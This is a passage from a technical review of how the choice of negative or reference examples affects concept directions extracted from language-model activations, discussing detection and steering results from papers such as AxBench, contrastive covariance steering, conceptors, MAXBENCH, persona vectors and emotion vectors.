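If all the errors come from the hard negatives, the AUROC on them is 0.77 if a quarter of the negatives are hard and 0.88 if half are. It is higher if the ordinary negatives account for some of the errors. Two methods with the same overall AUROC could therefore differ considerably on the hard negatives.

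The paper describes scoring a text by its highest token score or by the mean over its tokens, and the choice matters here too. One misleading occurrence of "bank" is enough to give a whole text a high score if the highest token score is used, whereas taking the mean dilutes its effect.

Wu and colleagues also tested detection of a rare concept by adding 3,600 negatives, so that about 1% of the texts were positive. They measured F1, which combines the share of accepted texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that the detector finds. Averaged over the four layers, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.75 for the difference of means and from 0.91 to 0.69 for the probe. In the rare condition, the difference of means had the higher F1 at all four layers, although the AUROCs were nearly equal.

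F1 can change so much because it depends on the few negatives with the highest scores. A test set might have 36 positives and 3,600 negatives, including 36 from one confusable class. If a detector accepts all the positives and the whole confusable class, half of what it accepts is wrong. Its AUROC is still at least 0.99 if all the other negatives score below the positives. F1 measured with many negatives is therefore a better warning of a confusable class than AUROC, although it doesn't identify the class.

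### Pairwise and one-sided features

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Jonathan Drechsel and Steffen Herbold test both ways of choosing negatives on 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. They also score related classes separately. They build features from activations and from gradients, which describe how the model's prediction error would change if its activations or parameters changed.

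The researchers use controlled pairs, such as a sentence about Carl that continues with "he" and an alternative with "she" in the same place. They record the activation at that word in each version and subtract the alternative's from the original's. The preceding text is identical, so anything it contributes equally to both activations cancels. AxBench's positives and negatives, by contrast, answer different instructions.

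Let $M_{ab}$ be the average activation when a word of class $b$ appears in sentences that originally had a word of class $a$. With equal numbers of examples, the pairwise feature that points from class $k$ to class $m$ is

$$\frac12\Big[(M_{mm}-M_{mk})+(M_{km}-M_{kk})\Big]$$

The one-sided feature for class $k$ uses only sentences from that class. If all the alternatives are equally common, it is

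$$M_{kk}-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}M_{kj}$$

With $K$ classes, there are $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise features and $K$ one-sided ones. The one-sided feature resembles the joint mean contrast, but it compares words within the target's own sentences. The target's word always fits those sentences, so the feature can also include the difference between a word that fits its sentence and one that doesn't. This difference cancels in the pairwise feature because each class supplies the fitting word half the time.

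None of the tasks has more than three classes, and three classes require three features under either construction, so the experiment can't show how the two constructions compare when there are many negatives. The three tasks with two classes can't distinguish the constructions, because each class has only one alternative. On these tasks, the pairwise and one-sided mean differences have identical detection scores in Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen-3.5-2B. Five more tasks allow only one-sided features, which leaves seven tasks for the comparison.

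The simplified model from earlier, with perpendicular class parts of equal length, predicts a trade-off for three classes. The table shows how far the target's mean score is above the mean score of each group, in units of the length of a class part. The calculation assumes that neutral text has no component along either direction.

| Feature | Neutral text | The other class in the pair | The third class |
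|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| One-sided | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

A pairwise feature, extracted using one reference class, should be best at separating the concept from that class. A one-sided feature, extracted using all the negatives together, is slightly worse at that separation, but it separates the concept from the third class better, and this gain is larger than the loss.

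### Scores against rivals and neutral text

Drechsel and Herbold call the other classes of the same feature rivals. For each class they compute four numbers: the AUROC against neutral text, the lowest AUROC against any rival, the share of neutral texts that a threshold correctly rejects, and the lowest such share for any rival. The class's detection score is the lowest of the four, so poor separation from even one rival keeps it low. They then average the scores over classes, which can hide a single class with a low score.

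A task about stored values shows why confusable negatives should be scored separately from neutral text. The model reads assignments such as "k1 = red; k2 = blue; k1 =" and must continue with "red". The alternative value is "blue", and the neutral examples are ordinary English text. In GPT-2, the mean difference separated correct values from neutral text with an AUROC of 1.000, but from alternative values with an AUROC of only 0.757. Recognizing the format is enough to rule out neutral text, but ruling out the alternative value requires knowing which value belongs to which key. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of negatives would have given an AUROC of 0.88.

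Across all ten models, mean differences of activations had the highest detection scores in the main comparison. They also detected the chosen concepts better than features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of features without concept labels.

The appendix compares pairwise and one-sided features on the tasks that allow both. The two kinds had similar average detection when they were computed as mean differences of activations. One-sided features were clearly better only for two methods that train a small encoder and decoder instead of averaging, one on activations and the other on activation gradients.

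Similar averages conceal one large difference. The race task has Asian, Black and White as its classes, each represented by many different words, while the language task asks whether a word is English, French or German. The mean difference had these detection scores:

| Model | Race, pairwise | Race, one-sided | Language, pairwise | Language, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.775 | 0.975 | 0.967 | 0.976 |
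| GPT-2 | 0.962 | 0.995 | 0.960 | 0.936 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.922 | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.931 | 0.995 | 0.983 | 0.989 |

For race, the one-sided feature was better in all four models, with an AUROC of at least 0.999 against the harder rival, compared with 0.86 to 0.97 for the pairwise features. The simplified model predicts this kind of advantage if the pairwise features also had to reject the third class, but the opposite if their only rival was the other class in the pair. The paper's definition of a rival fits either case, so the race result is not clear evidence that a joint reference separates two given classes better than a direct comparison does. The two constructions may also use different layers, because the researchers chose the layer by its detection score on validation data.

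On several tasks, the scores are already too close to 1 to show a difference. For instance, the three tasks about cities ask for a continent, a country or a language, and each has only three possible answers. The detector reads the activation at the answer word, after the model has received that word, so recognizing the word is almost enough to detect the concept.

### A neutral class between two poles

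The emotion task is harder because its test words don't appear in the training data. It has only two classes, positive and negative words, so it directly tests an opposite reference. In the same four models, the mean difference separated positive from negative better than it separated either from neutral text.

If neutral texts lie midway between the poles and all three groups have the same Gaussian spread, the AUROC against neutral text can be calculated from the AUROC between the poles, because each pole is half as far from neutral text as it is from the other pole. The last column gives this prediction.

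| Model | Positive against negative | A pole against neutral, measured | A pole against neutral, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.933 | 0.813 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 | 1.000 | 0.849 | at least 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.945 | 0.895 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.929 | 0.758 | 0.77 |

The measured values are averages over the two poles. The prediction is close for Qwen and somewhat low for Pythia, so much of these models' weakness against neutral text is expected for a line between opposites. GPT-2's direction separates the poles almost perfectly, but its score against neutral text is far below the prediction. The neutral texts may lie much closer to one pole than to the other, or they may vary more. Drechsel and Herbold found that some methods detect one pole much better than the other, which fits the first explanation.

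GPT-2's direction for positive emotion looks excellent when tested only on positive against negative words, but it could be poor at finding positive remarks in ordinary text, where most sentences are neutral. The one-sided construction would not help in this task, because negative words are the only alternative to positive ones. The negatives that define the direction would have to include neutral texts.

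### Trained probes with rival classes

Drechsel and Herbold also trained logistic probes on eight of the tasks in five models. Across these tasks and models, the published detection scores average 0.955 for the probes and 0.938 for the mean differences, which are pairwise wherever the task allows it. The probes had a small but systematic advantage on the religion task, whose classes are Christian, Muslim and Jewish. They scored at least 0.999 in every model, while the mean differences scored between 0.910 and 0.985.

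On emotion words, the method that scored higher depended on the model. In Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe scored 0.921 and the mean difference 0.712, but in Pythia-70M the probe scored 0.480 and the mean difference 0.716. A probe can use differences that don't show up in the means, but these may be specific to the words in the training data.

ReFT-r1's results differ most from those on AxBench, where it was level with the mean difference and the probe. On these eight tasks, its average detection score was only 0.56. Drechsel and Herbold suggest this may be because its training objective does not explicitly account for rival classes. The comparison with AxBench supports that explanation but does not prove it, because much else changed between the two experiments. The detector reads one word instead of a whole text, the researchers adapted the training to single words, and the score is the lowest of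 four numbers instead of an average. A detector that guesses would usually get less than 0.5 on such a score, because the lowest of four chance results is likely to be below their expected average.

The mean difference in AxBench also had no related classes among its training negatives. AxBench builds a direction against ordinary text and tests it partly on confusable text, while Drechsel and Herbold build their mean differences from related classes and test them on neutral text as well, so the two experiments test opposite kinds of transfer. A direct answer would require changing the training negatives from ordinary to confusable text while keeping the test fixed, and neither experiment does this.

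### True, false and neither

Marks and Tegmark's truth direction is the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones, so it doesn't depend on statements that are neither true nor false. A user who reads the score along this direction as a degree of truth assumes that statements that are neither fall near the middle.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define this third group by what a model has learned. Let $K_{\mathcal M}$ be the knowledge that model $\mathcal M$ acquired in training, and let $\zeta$ and $\xi$ be two thresholds. A statement $\phi$ belongs to one of three groups:

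| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| True | $P(\phi\mid K_{\mathcal M})\geq\zeta$ |
| False | $P(\neg\phi\mid K_{\mathcal M})\geq\xi$ |
| Neither | Both probabilities fall short of their thresholds |

A statement's label depends on the model. A correct statement about an obscure village may be true for one model and neither true nor false for another that never learned about the village. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets with all three labels. They also proposed a multiclass probe that combines multiple-instance learning, where one label applies to a set of examples, with conformal prediction, which attaches a measured degree of confidence to a classifier's answers.

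To see why one direction may not be enough, suppose that activations have two components, truth and familiarity. True statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0), and statements that the model knows nothing about at (0, −2). The possible directions give these scores, which are comparable only within a row:

| Direction | Vector | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True minus false | (2, 0) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
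| True minus the average of the others | (1.5, 1) | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| False minus the average of the others | (−1.5, 1) | −1.5 | 1.5 | −2 |
| Neither minus the average of the others | (0, −2) | 0 | 0 | 4 |

On the first direction, unfamiliar statements score around zero, as a statement with evenly balanced evidence might. A threshold at zero would classify about half of them as true. The joint direction for truth is better at rejecting them because it gives them a score of −2. But it does this by adding a familiarity component, so false statements about well-known things now score higher than statements about unknown ones. The joint directions for truth and falsehood are also no longer opposites, with a cosine of −0.38 instead of −1.

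If the statements that are neither true nor false lay exactly midway between the true ones and the false ones, the last direction would be the zero vector. A detector for these statements would then need two thresholds on the line from false to true.

Mixed labels can also bring familiarity into the first direction. Suppose a dataset has only human labels for true and false, and 10% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones are unfamiliar to the model. The means for the true and false labels are then (0.9, −0.2) and (−0.6, −0.8), and their difference is (1.5, 0.6), which points 22 degrees away from the truth component. If the two shares were equal, the difference would get shorter but keep its direction. A researcher can therefore reduce the problem, even without a third label, by matching the true and false statements for familiarity to the model.

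### Affirmative and negated statements

True and false statements can each be affirmative or negated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Germany" are both true, but only the first names the city's own country. A direction built only from affirmative statements might measure whether the city and country match rather than whether the statement is true.

Suppose that making a statement true changes the activation by $a+b$ in affirmative sentences and by $a-b$ in negated ones, where $a$ is truth in general and $b$ is the match between the names. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the affirmative direction $a+b$ separates true from false negated statements by

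$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b)=\lVert a\rVert^2-\lVert b\rVert^2$$

If $b$ is longer than $a$, true negated statements score below false ones. Averaging the difference over equal shares of affirmative and negated statements cancels $b$ and leaves $a$. Including both forms in only one class would not work, because the difference would then also reflect the presence of negation.

To find such a failure, a researcher has to divide the true statements as well as the false ones. Take $\lVert a\rVert^2=1$ and $\lVert b\rVert^2=2$, and suppose that negation itself doesn't move the score. The affirmative direction gives these average scores:

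| Form | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Negated | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Without noise, true statements outscore false ones in three of the four possible comparisons. In the fourth, between negated statements, every true statement scores below every false one. If a tenth of the true statements and a tenth of the false ones are negated, this comparison makes up only 1% of all true-false pairs, so the overall AUROC is still 0.99.

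## Steering experiments

If a concept direction contains something besides the concept, a detector that uses it gives some texts the wrong score. Steering with it adds the extra component to the model's activations, which can affect the generated text. For example, a joy vector that also contains diary style may make the model write diary entries. Steering experiments can therefore show whether a reference removed enough of the extra component, but only indirectly, through ratings of the output.

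### Subtracting the average of general text

Mean-centring is an early joint reference. The method in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* subtracts the average activation over a sample of training text, which mixes many kinds of text and needs no class labels. The paper writes an activation from the target texts as

$$x_i=\alpha_i f+b+v_i$$

where $f$ is the behavior that the target texts share, $b$ is an offset common to all activations, and $v_i$ is everything else. Over many activations the $v_i$ average out, so the target mean approaches a multiple of $f$ plus $b$. The mean of the training sample approximates $b$, and subtracting it leaves the multiple of $f$.

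The $v_i$ average out only if the target texts have nothing in common besides the behavior. If all the fantasy texts are short stories, the direction also contains the difference between short stories and general text. Subtracting the average activation for stories in other genres would remove that difference.

In a test on stories, the researchers listed the vocabulary words that score highest on each genre's vector in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the offset gave fantasy, science fiction and sports the same top five words, which included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

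Centring also improved vectors that make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the average of the model's activations over examples of the task. At layer 15 of GPT-J, steering with these vectors gave the right answer 29.2% of the time without centring and 45.7% with it, averaged over six tasks. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. Centring did not help at every layer.

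Both tests compare subtracting a general average with subtracting nothing. A third test includes an opposite reference. The researchers steered GPT-2 Small as it continued toxic comments, using either a centred vector from loving texts or the difference between "Love" and "Hate". The centred vector produced less toxic and more positive continuations. However, it came from a dataset of loving texts, while the other vector came from only two words, so the result could be due to a better average for the target rather than the choice of reference.

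### How contrastive covariance steering works

Xenos and colleagues start from the joint mean contrast $\delta_t=\mu_t-\mu_G$ and remove part of it. Contrastive covariance steering first measures the scatter of every class around the grand mean:

$$S_c=\Sigma_c+\delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance within class $c$. Along any axis, the scatter is the variance of the class plus the squared distance of its mean from the grand mean. The method then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from the target's, with a weight $r$:

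$$A_t=S_t-\frac{r}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq t}S_j$$

The leading eigenvectors of $A_t$ are the axes on which the target scatters most after this penalty. The method keeps $k$ of them as the columns of a matrix $W_t$ and projects the mean contrast onto them:

$$v_t=W_tW_t^\top\delta_t$$

Xenos and colleagues scale $v_t$ to unit length and add it at a single layer, in proportion to the length of each token's activation. A strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation.

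Like Fisher's discriminant, the method favors axes on which the negatives vary little. But it keeps or drops whole axes instead of dividing by the variance, so it doesn't have to invert a matrix. It always keeps $k$ axes, so if $r$ is large, the penalty may outweigh the target's scatter on some of them.

Take contentment at (2, 0), grief at (−4, 0) and elation at (3, 1) again, with variance 1 within each class. With $k=1$, the method gives these directions:

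| Weight $r$ | Direction | Margin over grief | Margin over elation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.5, −0.5) | 5.88 | −0.78 |
| 1 | (1, −4.8) | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 10 | (1, −7.6) | 0.79 | 0.86 |

With no penalty, the result is the joint mean contrast, which ranks elation above contentment. Contentment ranks first for any $r$ above 0.21. At $r=1$ the smaller margin is 0.78, compared with 0.38 for Fisher's discriminant and 0.85 for the best possible direction. Keeping both axes would retain the whole plane and bring back the joint mean contrast.

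With $k=1$, the method projects the mean contrast onto a single axis and then rescales it, so the contrast only decides which way to steer along that axis. Tuning gave $k=1$ for 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. For these concepts, the axis comes from the scatter matrices, which also include the class means.

A filtered vector may not steer well. In this example, the direction for $r=1$ is 67 degrees away from the joint mean contrast and points mostly downward. The average grief text starts 6 units from contentment, and moving it along this direction never brings it closer than 5.9 units, while moving it along the joint mean contrast brings it within 1.2 units. Filtering could still help with real mean contrasts, because they also contain topic and style, which this example leaves out.

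### The effects of centring and projection

Xenos and colleagues compared their method with six other steering methods on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. On AxBench, another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so one low rating keeps it low.

The plain difference of means in this comparison subtracts the mean of AxBench's shared negatives, a neutral reference. Subtracting the grand mean instead improved the score in all three models. Projection added 0.28 to 0.36 points to the plain difference and 0.17 to 0.19 points to the centred one. The complete method led the plain difference by 0.36 to 0.47 points, so if both comparisons used the same settings, centring alone must have added between 0.17 and 0.30 points.

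This is fairly direct evidence that a joint reference works better than a neutral one, because the target texts stay the same and only the reference changes. Projection helps less after centring, so the two steps probably remove some of the same nuisance variation.

One candidate is the writer's style, because GPT-4o mini wrote AxBench's positive examples but not its shared negatives. The texts for other concepts come from the same writer as the target's texts, so including them in the average cancels most of that difference. With $N$ other concepts and the shared negatives in the average, the fraction that remains is

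$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

The figure is 17% with 5 other concepts, 9% with 10, and 2% with 50. If this explains the gain, a neutral set generated by GPT-4o mini would work about as well as the joint reference, and the advantage on AxBench would be weaker evidence of an advantage on other datasets.

The experiment on the number of extra concepts is consistent with this explanation. Xenos and colleagues evaluated 20 concepts and drew the extra ones from 470 others, repeating the draw five times for each pool size. Without extra concepts, the shared set is the only negative class, and centring changes only the vector's length. Most of the gain came from adding the first 5 to 10 concepts, which would also remove most of the writer's style.

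The decline at 50 extra concepts doesn't fit this explanation, because even less of the writer's style should remain. Xenos and colleagues mention noise and correlated concepts as possible reasons. A larger pool is more likely to contain concepts closely related to the target. The filter then penalizes axes along which those concepts vary, including some that the target needs, so it may remove part of the target concept.

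The settings for the emotion benchmark suggest the same problem. Tuning set $r=0$, which switches off the penalty on the other emotions, in five of the 21 combinations of seven emotions and three models. The weights for the three models were 0, 0 and 0.3 for contempt and 0.3 each for disgust, but 10, 30 and 10 for happiness. Contempt and disgust are similar to anger, while happiness isn't obviously similar to any other emotion on the list. The pattern fits Kuli's experiment with Moshi, where removing everything the emotions shared made anger and happiness unrecognizable. With so few emotions, though, it could be a coincidence.

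Projection also helped when there were no other classes to learn from. TruthfulQA, another of the benchmarks, has only truthful and untruthful answers. The two means then lie equally far from the grand mean, in opposite directions, and the matrix simplifies to

$$A_t=\Sigma_t-r\,\Sigma_n+(1-r)\,\delta_t\delta_t^\top$$

where $\Sigma_n$ is the covariance of the untruthful answers. At $r=1$ the class means drop out of the filter. What remains are the axes on which truthful answers vary more than untruthful ones. Tuning chose exactly this weight in five of six cases, two for each model. In Gemma-2-9B, the product of truthfulness and informativeness, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 84.8 with the plain difference and 92.2 with the complete method.

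This gain can't come from comparing the target with many classes or from the reference, because there are only two classes and centring doesn't change the direction in that case. The result supports projection, but it isn't clear why truthful answers should need axes on which they vary more.

The result also qualifies the argument for plain means. Filtering increases the average squared distance, the measure used in Im and Li's theorem, but the filtered vectors produced better-rated text, so a vector that is closer in activation space evidently doesn't always steer better.

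Part of the advantage comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose $k$ and $r$ separately for each concept by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts, and picked the steering strength that scored best on those prompts. The plain difference requires tuning only the strength. With $k=32$ and $r=1$ for every concept, the AxBench score in Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.84 after tuning and 0.48 for the plain difference, so about 60% of the lead remains without tuning $k$ and $r$. Asking the model to include the concept scored higher than both methods, at 1.03.

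Xenos and colleagues ran all these tests on their own method, but they also asked 23 people to rate 296 responses without knowing which method produced each one. The raters ranked the five methods in the same order as the language model did, and preferred contrastive covariance steering to each of the others on 58% to 67% of the instructions. The human study didn't include the centred vector without projection, so it supports the complete method more than the joint reference.

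### A planted topic

To see what the filter removes, Xenos and colleagues put an irrelevant topic into the training data for ten AxBench concepts. They grouped the instructions into five topics by clustering activations, then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

| Vector | Score, natural mix | Score, 90% one topic | Cosine with the topic, 90% one topic |
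|---|---|---|---|
| Joint mean contrast | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| Joint mean contrast, topic direction deleted | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

With the skewed data, the joint mean contrast pointed mostly toward the topic, and its score fell by 46%. Deleting the topic direction restored the score, so the topic caused the drop. This deletion requires topic labels, whereas contrastive covariance steering kept 88% of its score using only concept labels.

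The paper does not report which classes received the skewed mix. If all the classes had received it equally, the topic would have cancelled in the subtraction, so the high cosine suggests that the topic was much more common in the target's texts than in the other classes. An unequal mix is harder than an equal one for any mean contrast to handle, whether joint or pairwise.

It is also hard for the filter, because a topic that mostly occurs with the target looks like part of the concept. To estimate how hard, suppose that texts on the topic lie one unit farther along some axis than other texts. Let the topic make up 90% of the target's texts and 20% of the texts in each of nine other classes. The target's scatter along the axis is then

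$$0.9\times0.1+(0.9\times0.7)^2\approx0.49$$

The first term is the variance within the target, and the second is the squared distance of its mean from the grand mean. The same calculation gives about 0.16 for each of the other classes. At $r=1$ the value for the topic axis is positive, which favors keeping it in the filter. The penalty outweighs the target's scatter only if $r$ is above about 3.

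In the main AxBench experiment, tuning set the weight to at least 3 for 38 of the 50 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. The success with the planted topic may therefore depend on tuning, and the default of $r=1$ might not work as well.

If none of the other classes mentioned the topic, $r$ would have to exceed about 90 in the same calculation. The method learns what to ignore from variation among the negatives, so a researcher who suspects a confound should choose negatives that vary in it. Matching the topics across classes would be safer, because the topic would then cancel before any filtering.

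### Opposite references and absence

AxBench can be used to compare a neutral reference with a joint one, but most of its concepts have no opposite to serve as a reference. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* compares an opposite reference with a neutral one for sentiment, political stance and expressions of depression, in five models. For example, if a sentence describes a film as wonderful, the opposite sentence describes it as awful, while the neutral one might just give the film's length.

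A conceptor is a matrix that filters activations, keeping more of some axes than of others. If $R$ is the covariance of the activations used to build it, then

$$C=R\,(R+\lambda I)^{-1}$$

An axis with variance $q$ keeps the fraction $q/(q+\lambda)$ of its component, so high-variance axes pass almost unchanged. The researchers built each conceptor from the positive texts together with either their opposites or the neutral texts. They used it to amplify an activation's distance from the midpoint $c$ between the two groups:

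$$h'=h+t\,C(h-c)$$

Adding a mean difference shifts every activation by the same vector, but the shift from amplification depends on where the activation lies. Ideally, amplification makes positive texts more positive and negative texts more negative. The researchers tested this by applying a fixed positive-versus-negative classifier to the changed activations. The table shows the change in evidence for each text's own pole (positive or negative), averaged over 30 conditions.

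| Method | Opposite reference, positive texts | Opposite reference, negative texts | Neutral reference, positive texts | Neutral reference, negative texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the mean difference | +0.294 | −0.294 | +0.055 | −0.055 |
| Amplifying one axis | +0.002 | +0.000 | +0.018 | −0.015 |
| Amplifying 20 axes | +0.030 | +0.032 | +0.018 | −0.008 |

Amplifying 20 axes strengthened both poles in all 30 conditions with an opposite reference, but in only 7 with a neutral one. The result in the first row follows from arithmetic. Adding one vector changes a linear classifier's score by the same amount for every text, so any gain for positive texts is an equal loss for negative ones.

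The failure with a neutral reference is more informative. If negative, neutral and positive texts lay on a straight line in that order, negative texts would be even farther below the midpoint between neutral and positive, and amplification would push them down. It would strengthen both poles. Suppose instead that both poles differ from neutral text in some shared way, such as emotional charge. Put neutral text at (0, 0), positive text at (1, $a$) and negative text at (−1, $a$). The neutral reference gives the direction (1, $a$) and the midpoint (0.5, $a/2$), and the score of negative text relative to that midpoint is

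$$(-1.5,\;a/2)\cdot(1,\;a)=\frac{a^2}{2}-1.5$$

If $a$ is greater than 1.73, this is positive. Negative text then counts as showing the concept, and amplification makes it look more positive. In the first row of the table, the neutral reference moved the classifier's score 19% as far as the opposite reference did for equal step lengths, which suggests that $a$ is roughly 5.

The estimate is crude because it treats the averages over 30 conditions as a single case. Quirks of the neutral sentences would also have the same effect as emotional charge. But both results suggest that a sentiment direction extracted with a neutral reference mostly captures whether a text expresses an opinion at all. The test measures only whether that opinion is positive or negative, so it favors using the opposite sentiment as the reference. A researcher who wants to make neutral text opinionated may still need the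 component that separates the two.

The experiment also gives evidence on how many directions a contrast needs. For political stance, the line along the mean difference kept about 24% of the squared length of new activations, measured from the midpoint, while 20 axes kept about 52%. Going from one axis to 20 added 7 percentage points for sentiment, 15 for political stance and 13 for depression.

Most of what the extra axes preserve may be topic or wording. In 25 of 30 cases, a single axis derived from the means predicted which pole a text belonged to better than 20 axes did. The extra axes did not help with generated text either. A language model judged whether steered responses expressed the target pole more strongly than unsteered ones. It found that they did in 47% of comparisons for the full filter, 50% for a filter with a single axis, 13% for adding a mean difference, and 74% for prompting.

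Preserving more of the activation therefore didn't produce stronger steering. The large gap between filtering with one axis and adding a mean difference shows that the method of applying a direction can matter more than the number of directions.

### One vector for many classes

Some concepts cover many classes. "Animal" includes lions, frogs and bees, so steering with a vector for it should not always produce a lion. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of representing six such concepts, including animals, countries and days of the week, in four models.

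The researchers use sentences that stop just before the relevant word, such as a description of a country without its name. The single direction is the mean activation for the whole concept minus the mean for unrelated examples. The alternative is a subspace. To build it, they stack the differences between every pair of class means, $\mu_i-\mu_j$, in a matrix and keep up to 16 main axes.

A subspace built this way does not depend on whether one starts from pairwise differences or joint contrasts. Summing over all pairs gives

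$$\sum_{i<j}(\mu_i-\mu_j)(\mu_i-\mu_j)^\top=K\sum_c\delta_c\delta_c^\top$$

The left side determines the main axes of the pairwise differences, and the right side determines those of the joint mean contrasts, so the two sets of axes are identical. A researcher has to choose a reference only when reducing the classes to one vector for one target.

To steer, Appapogu and colleagues sampled random points $s$ from each representation and moved the activation part of the way toward them:

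$$h'=(1-\alpha)h+\alpha s$$

They rated the outputs for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, as in AxBench, and added a diversity score, which is high if the outputs mention many animals of different kinds. The final score is the harmonic mean of the four scores and ranges from 0 to 2.

| Representation in Gemma-3-1B | Concept | Fluency | Diversity | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
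| Single direction | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Subspace of pairwise differences around the concept's mean | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.59 |

The subspace scored much higher than the single direction. The rating for the concept rose by 1.01 and diversity by only 0.11, so the gain did not come mainly from more varied outputs.

Much of this gain came from centering the subspace on the mean activation of the concept's examples, whereas the single direction runs through the origin. Sampling around the same mean in all directions, without learned axes, achieved 64% of the improvement in the final score. When Appapogu and colleagues moved the subspaces to the origin, scores fell in all four models. The number of axes made little difference, and even one axis through the mean did well. In the three larger models, sampling in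 all directions worked much less well, and the choice of axes mattered more.

The comparison puts the single direction at a disadvantage. As the paper describes the sampling, points on a line through the origin are equally likely to fall on either side of the origin, so half of them point away from the concept. Moving toward a point on this line also shrinks the part that all activations share. Adding the vector in the usual way avoids both problems. Appapogu and colleagues tried that too and found that the model often kept returning to a few members of the concept. This finding supports the claim that one vector gives too little variety, but the score of 1.04 doesn't measure how well an ordinary steering vector expresses a concept.

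The offset is a mean with nothing subtracted, which seems to make the choice of reference unnecessary. Rearranging the steering formula shows where the reference went:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(s-h)$$

The activation moves toward the sampled point, so each text serves as its own reference. In the contentment example, grief and elation texts would each move straight toward contentment. No single added vector can do that for both, whether it comes from one reference class or from all of them.

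The subspace method also removes a fraction $\alpha$ of everything else in the activation, including the text's subject. In Gemma-3-1B, it scored 1.43 for relevance to the instruction, compared with 1.65 for prompting. Adding a single vector leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so it may still be better when the texts to be steered are similar enough that their average is a reasonable starting point for all of them.

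## The negatives chosen in published extractions

Researchers who extract a direction to study something other than the extraction method, such as a model's emotions or character, usually choose one set of negatives and then test the resulting vector. This can show that the vector steers the model or detects the concept, but not how the choice of negatives affected it, unless someone also tries other negatives.

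### Persona vectors and opposing prompts

A persona vector is a concept direction for a character trait such as sycophancy. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the vectors can detect shifts in a model's character after further training, and Chen and colleagues also proposed preventing such shifts by steering with the vectors during training.

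*Persona Matters* (2026) applies the recipe to seven traits relevant to education. For each trait, one system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) encourages the trait and another elicits its opposite. Each prompt has five wordings. The model answers 20 questions under both prompts. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that score at least 50 out of 100 on both trait expression and coherence. The persona vector is the mean activation over the positive answers minus the mean over the negative ones, so it is a pairwise mean difference with an opposite reference.

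The recipe can also produce a different kind of reference. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, describes its negatives as responses that do not express the trait. For sarcasm, an instruction to be earnest would give an opposite reference, while an instruction to avoid sarcasm would give a more neutral one. Both vectors would be labeled "sarcasm", but with the earnest reference, a falling score during a conversation could mean that the model has become less sarcastic or more earnest, and we couldn't tell which from the score.

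None of these recipes gives a trait a second opposite. *PERSONA* (2026) comes closest by changing the language model that writes the opposing prompts. Even when a small open model wrote them, the resulting vectors still worked on a personality benchmark when applied to LLaMA-3-8B. A different prompt-writing model might choose a different opposite, but the experiment doesn't control this. Stable benchmark scores also don't show that the vectors stayed the same. In Feature Stories, changing the model that wrote the stories noticeably rotated the directions, while classification remained almost perfect.

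*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) varies the form of the text, extracting a vector for evil from character descriptions, dialogue and narration. The vectors from all three forms produced significant steering, which supports the claim that the vector isn't tied to one kind of text. But the target texts changed form along with the negatives, and the contrast between them stayed the same.

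### Emotion vectors and the average of 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted their emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* describes the recipe and repeats it on Gemma 2 27B. Claude wrote 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The activations are averages over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. With $\mu_e$ as the mean for emotion $e$ and $\mu_G$ as the grand mean, the vector is

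$$v_e=(I-UU^\top)(\mu_e-\mu_G)$$

The reference is the average of the emotions. Subtracting it cancels topic, because every emotion has the same number of stories on every topic. Neutral dialogues supply only the axes to delete, the columns of $U$. In Gemma, deleting these axes removed 18% of the vectors' variance.

The replication validates the vectors mainly by how they are arranged relative to one another. The two largest axes of variation account for 26.7% and 13.4% of the variance, compared with about 27% and 14% in Claude. Positions along these axes correlate with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The correlation for arousal is 0.67, compared with 0.66 in the original, but this result holds only with all 171 emotions and a late layer, so the replication does not report it as confirmed.

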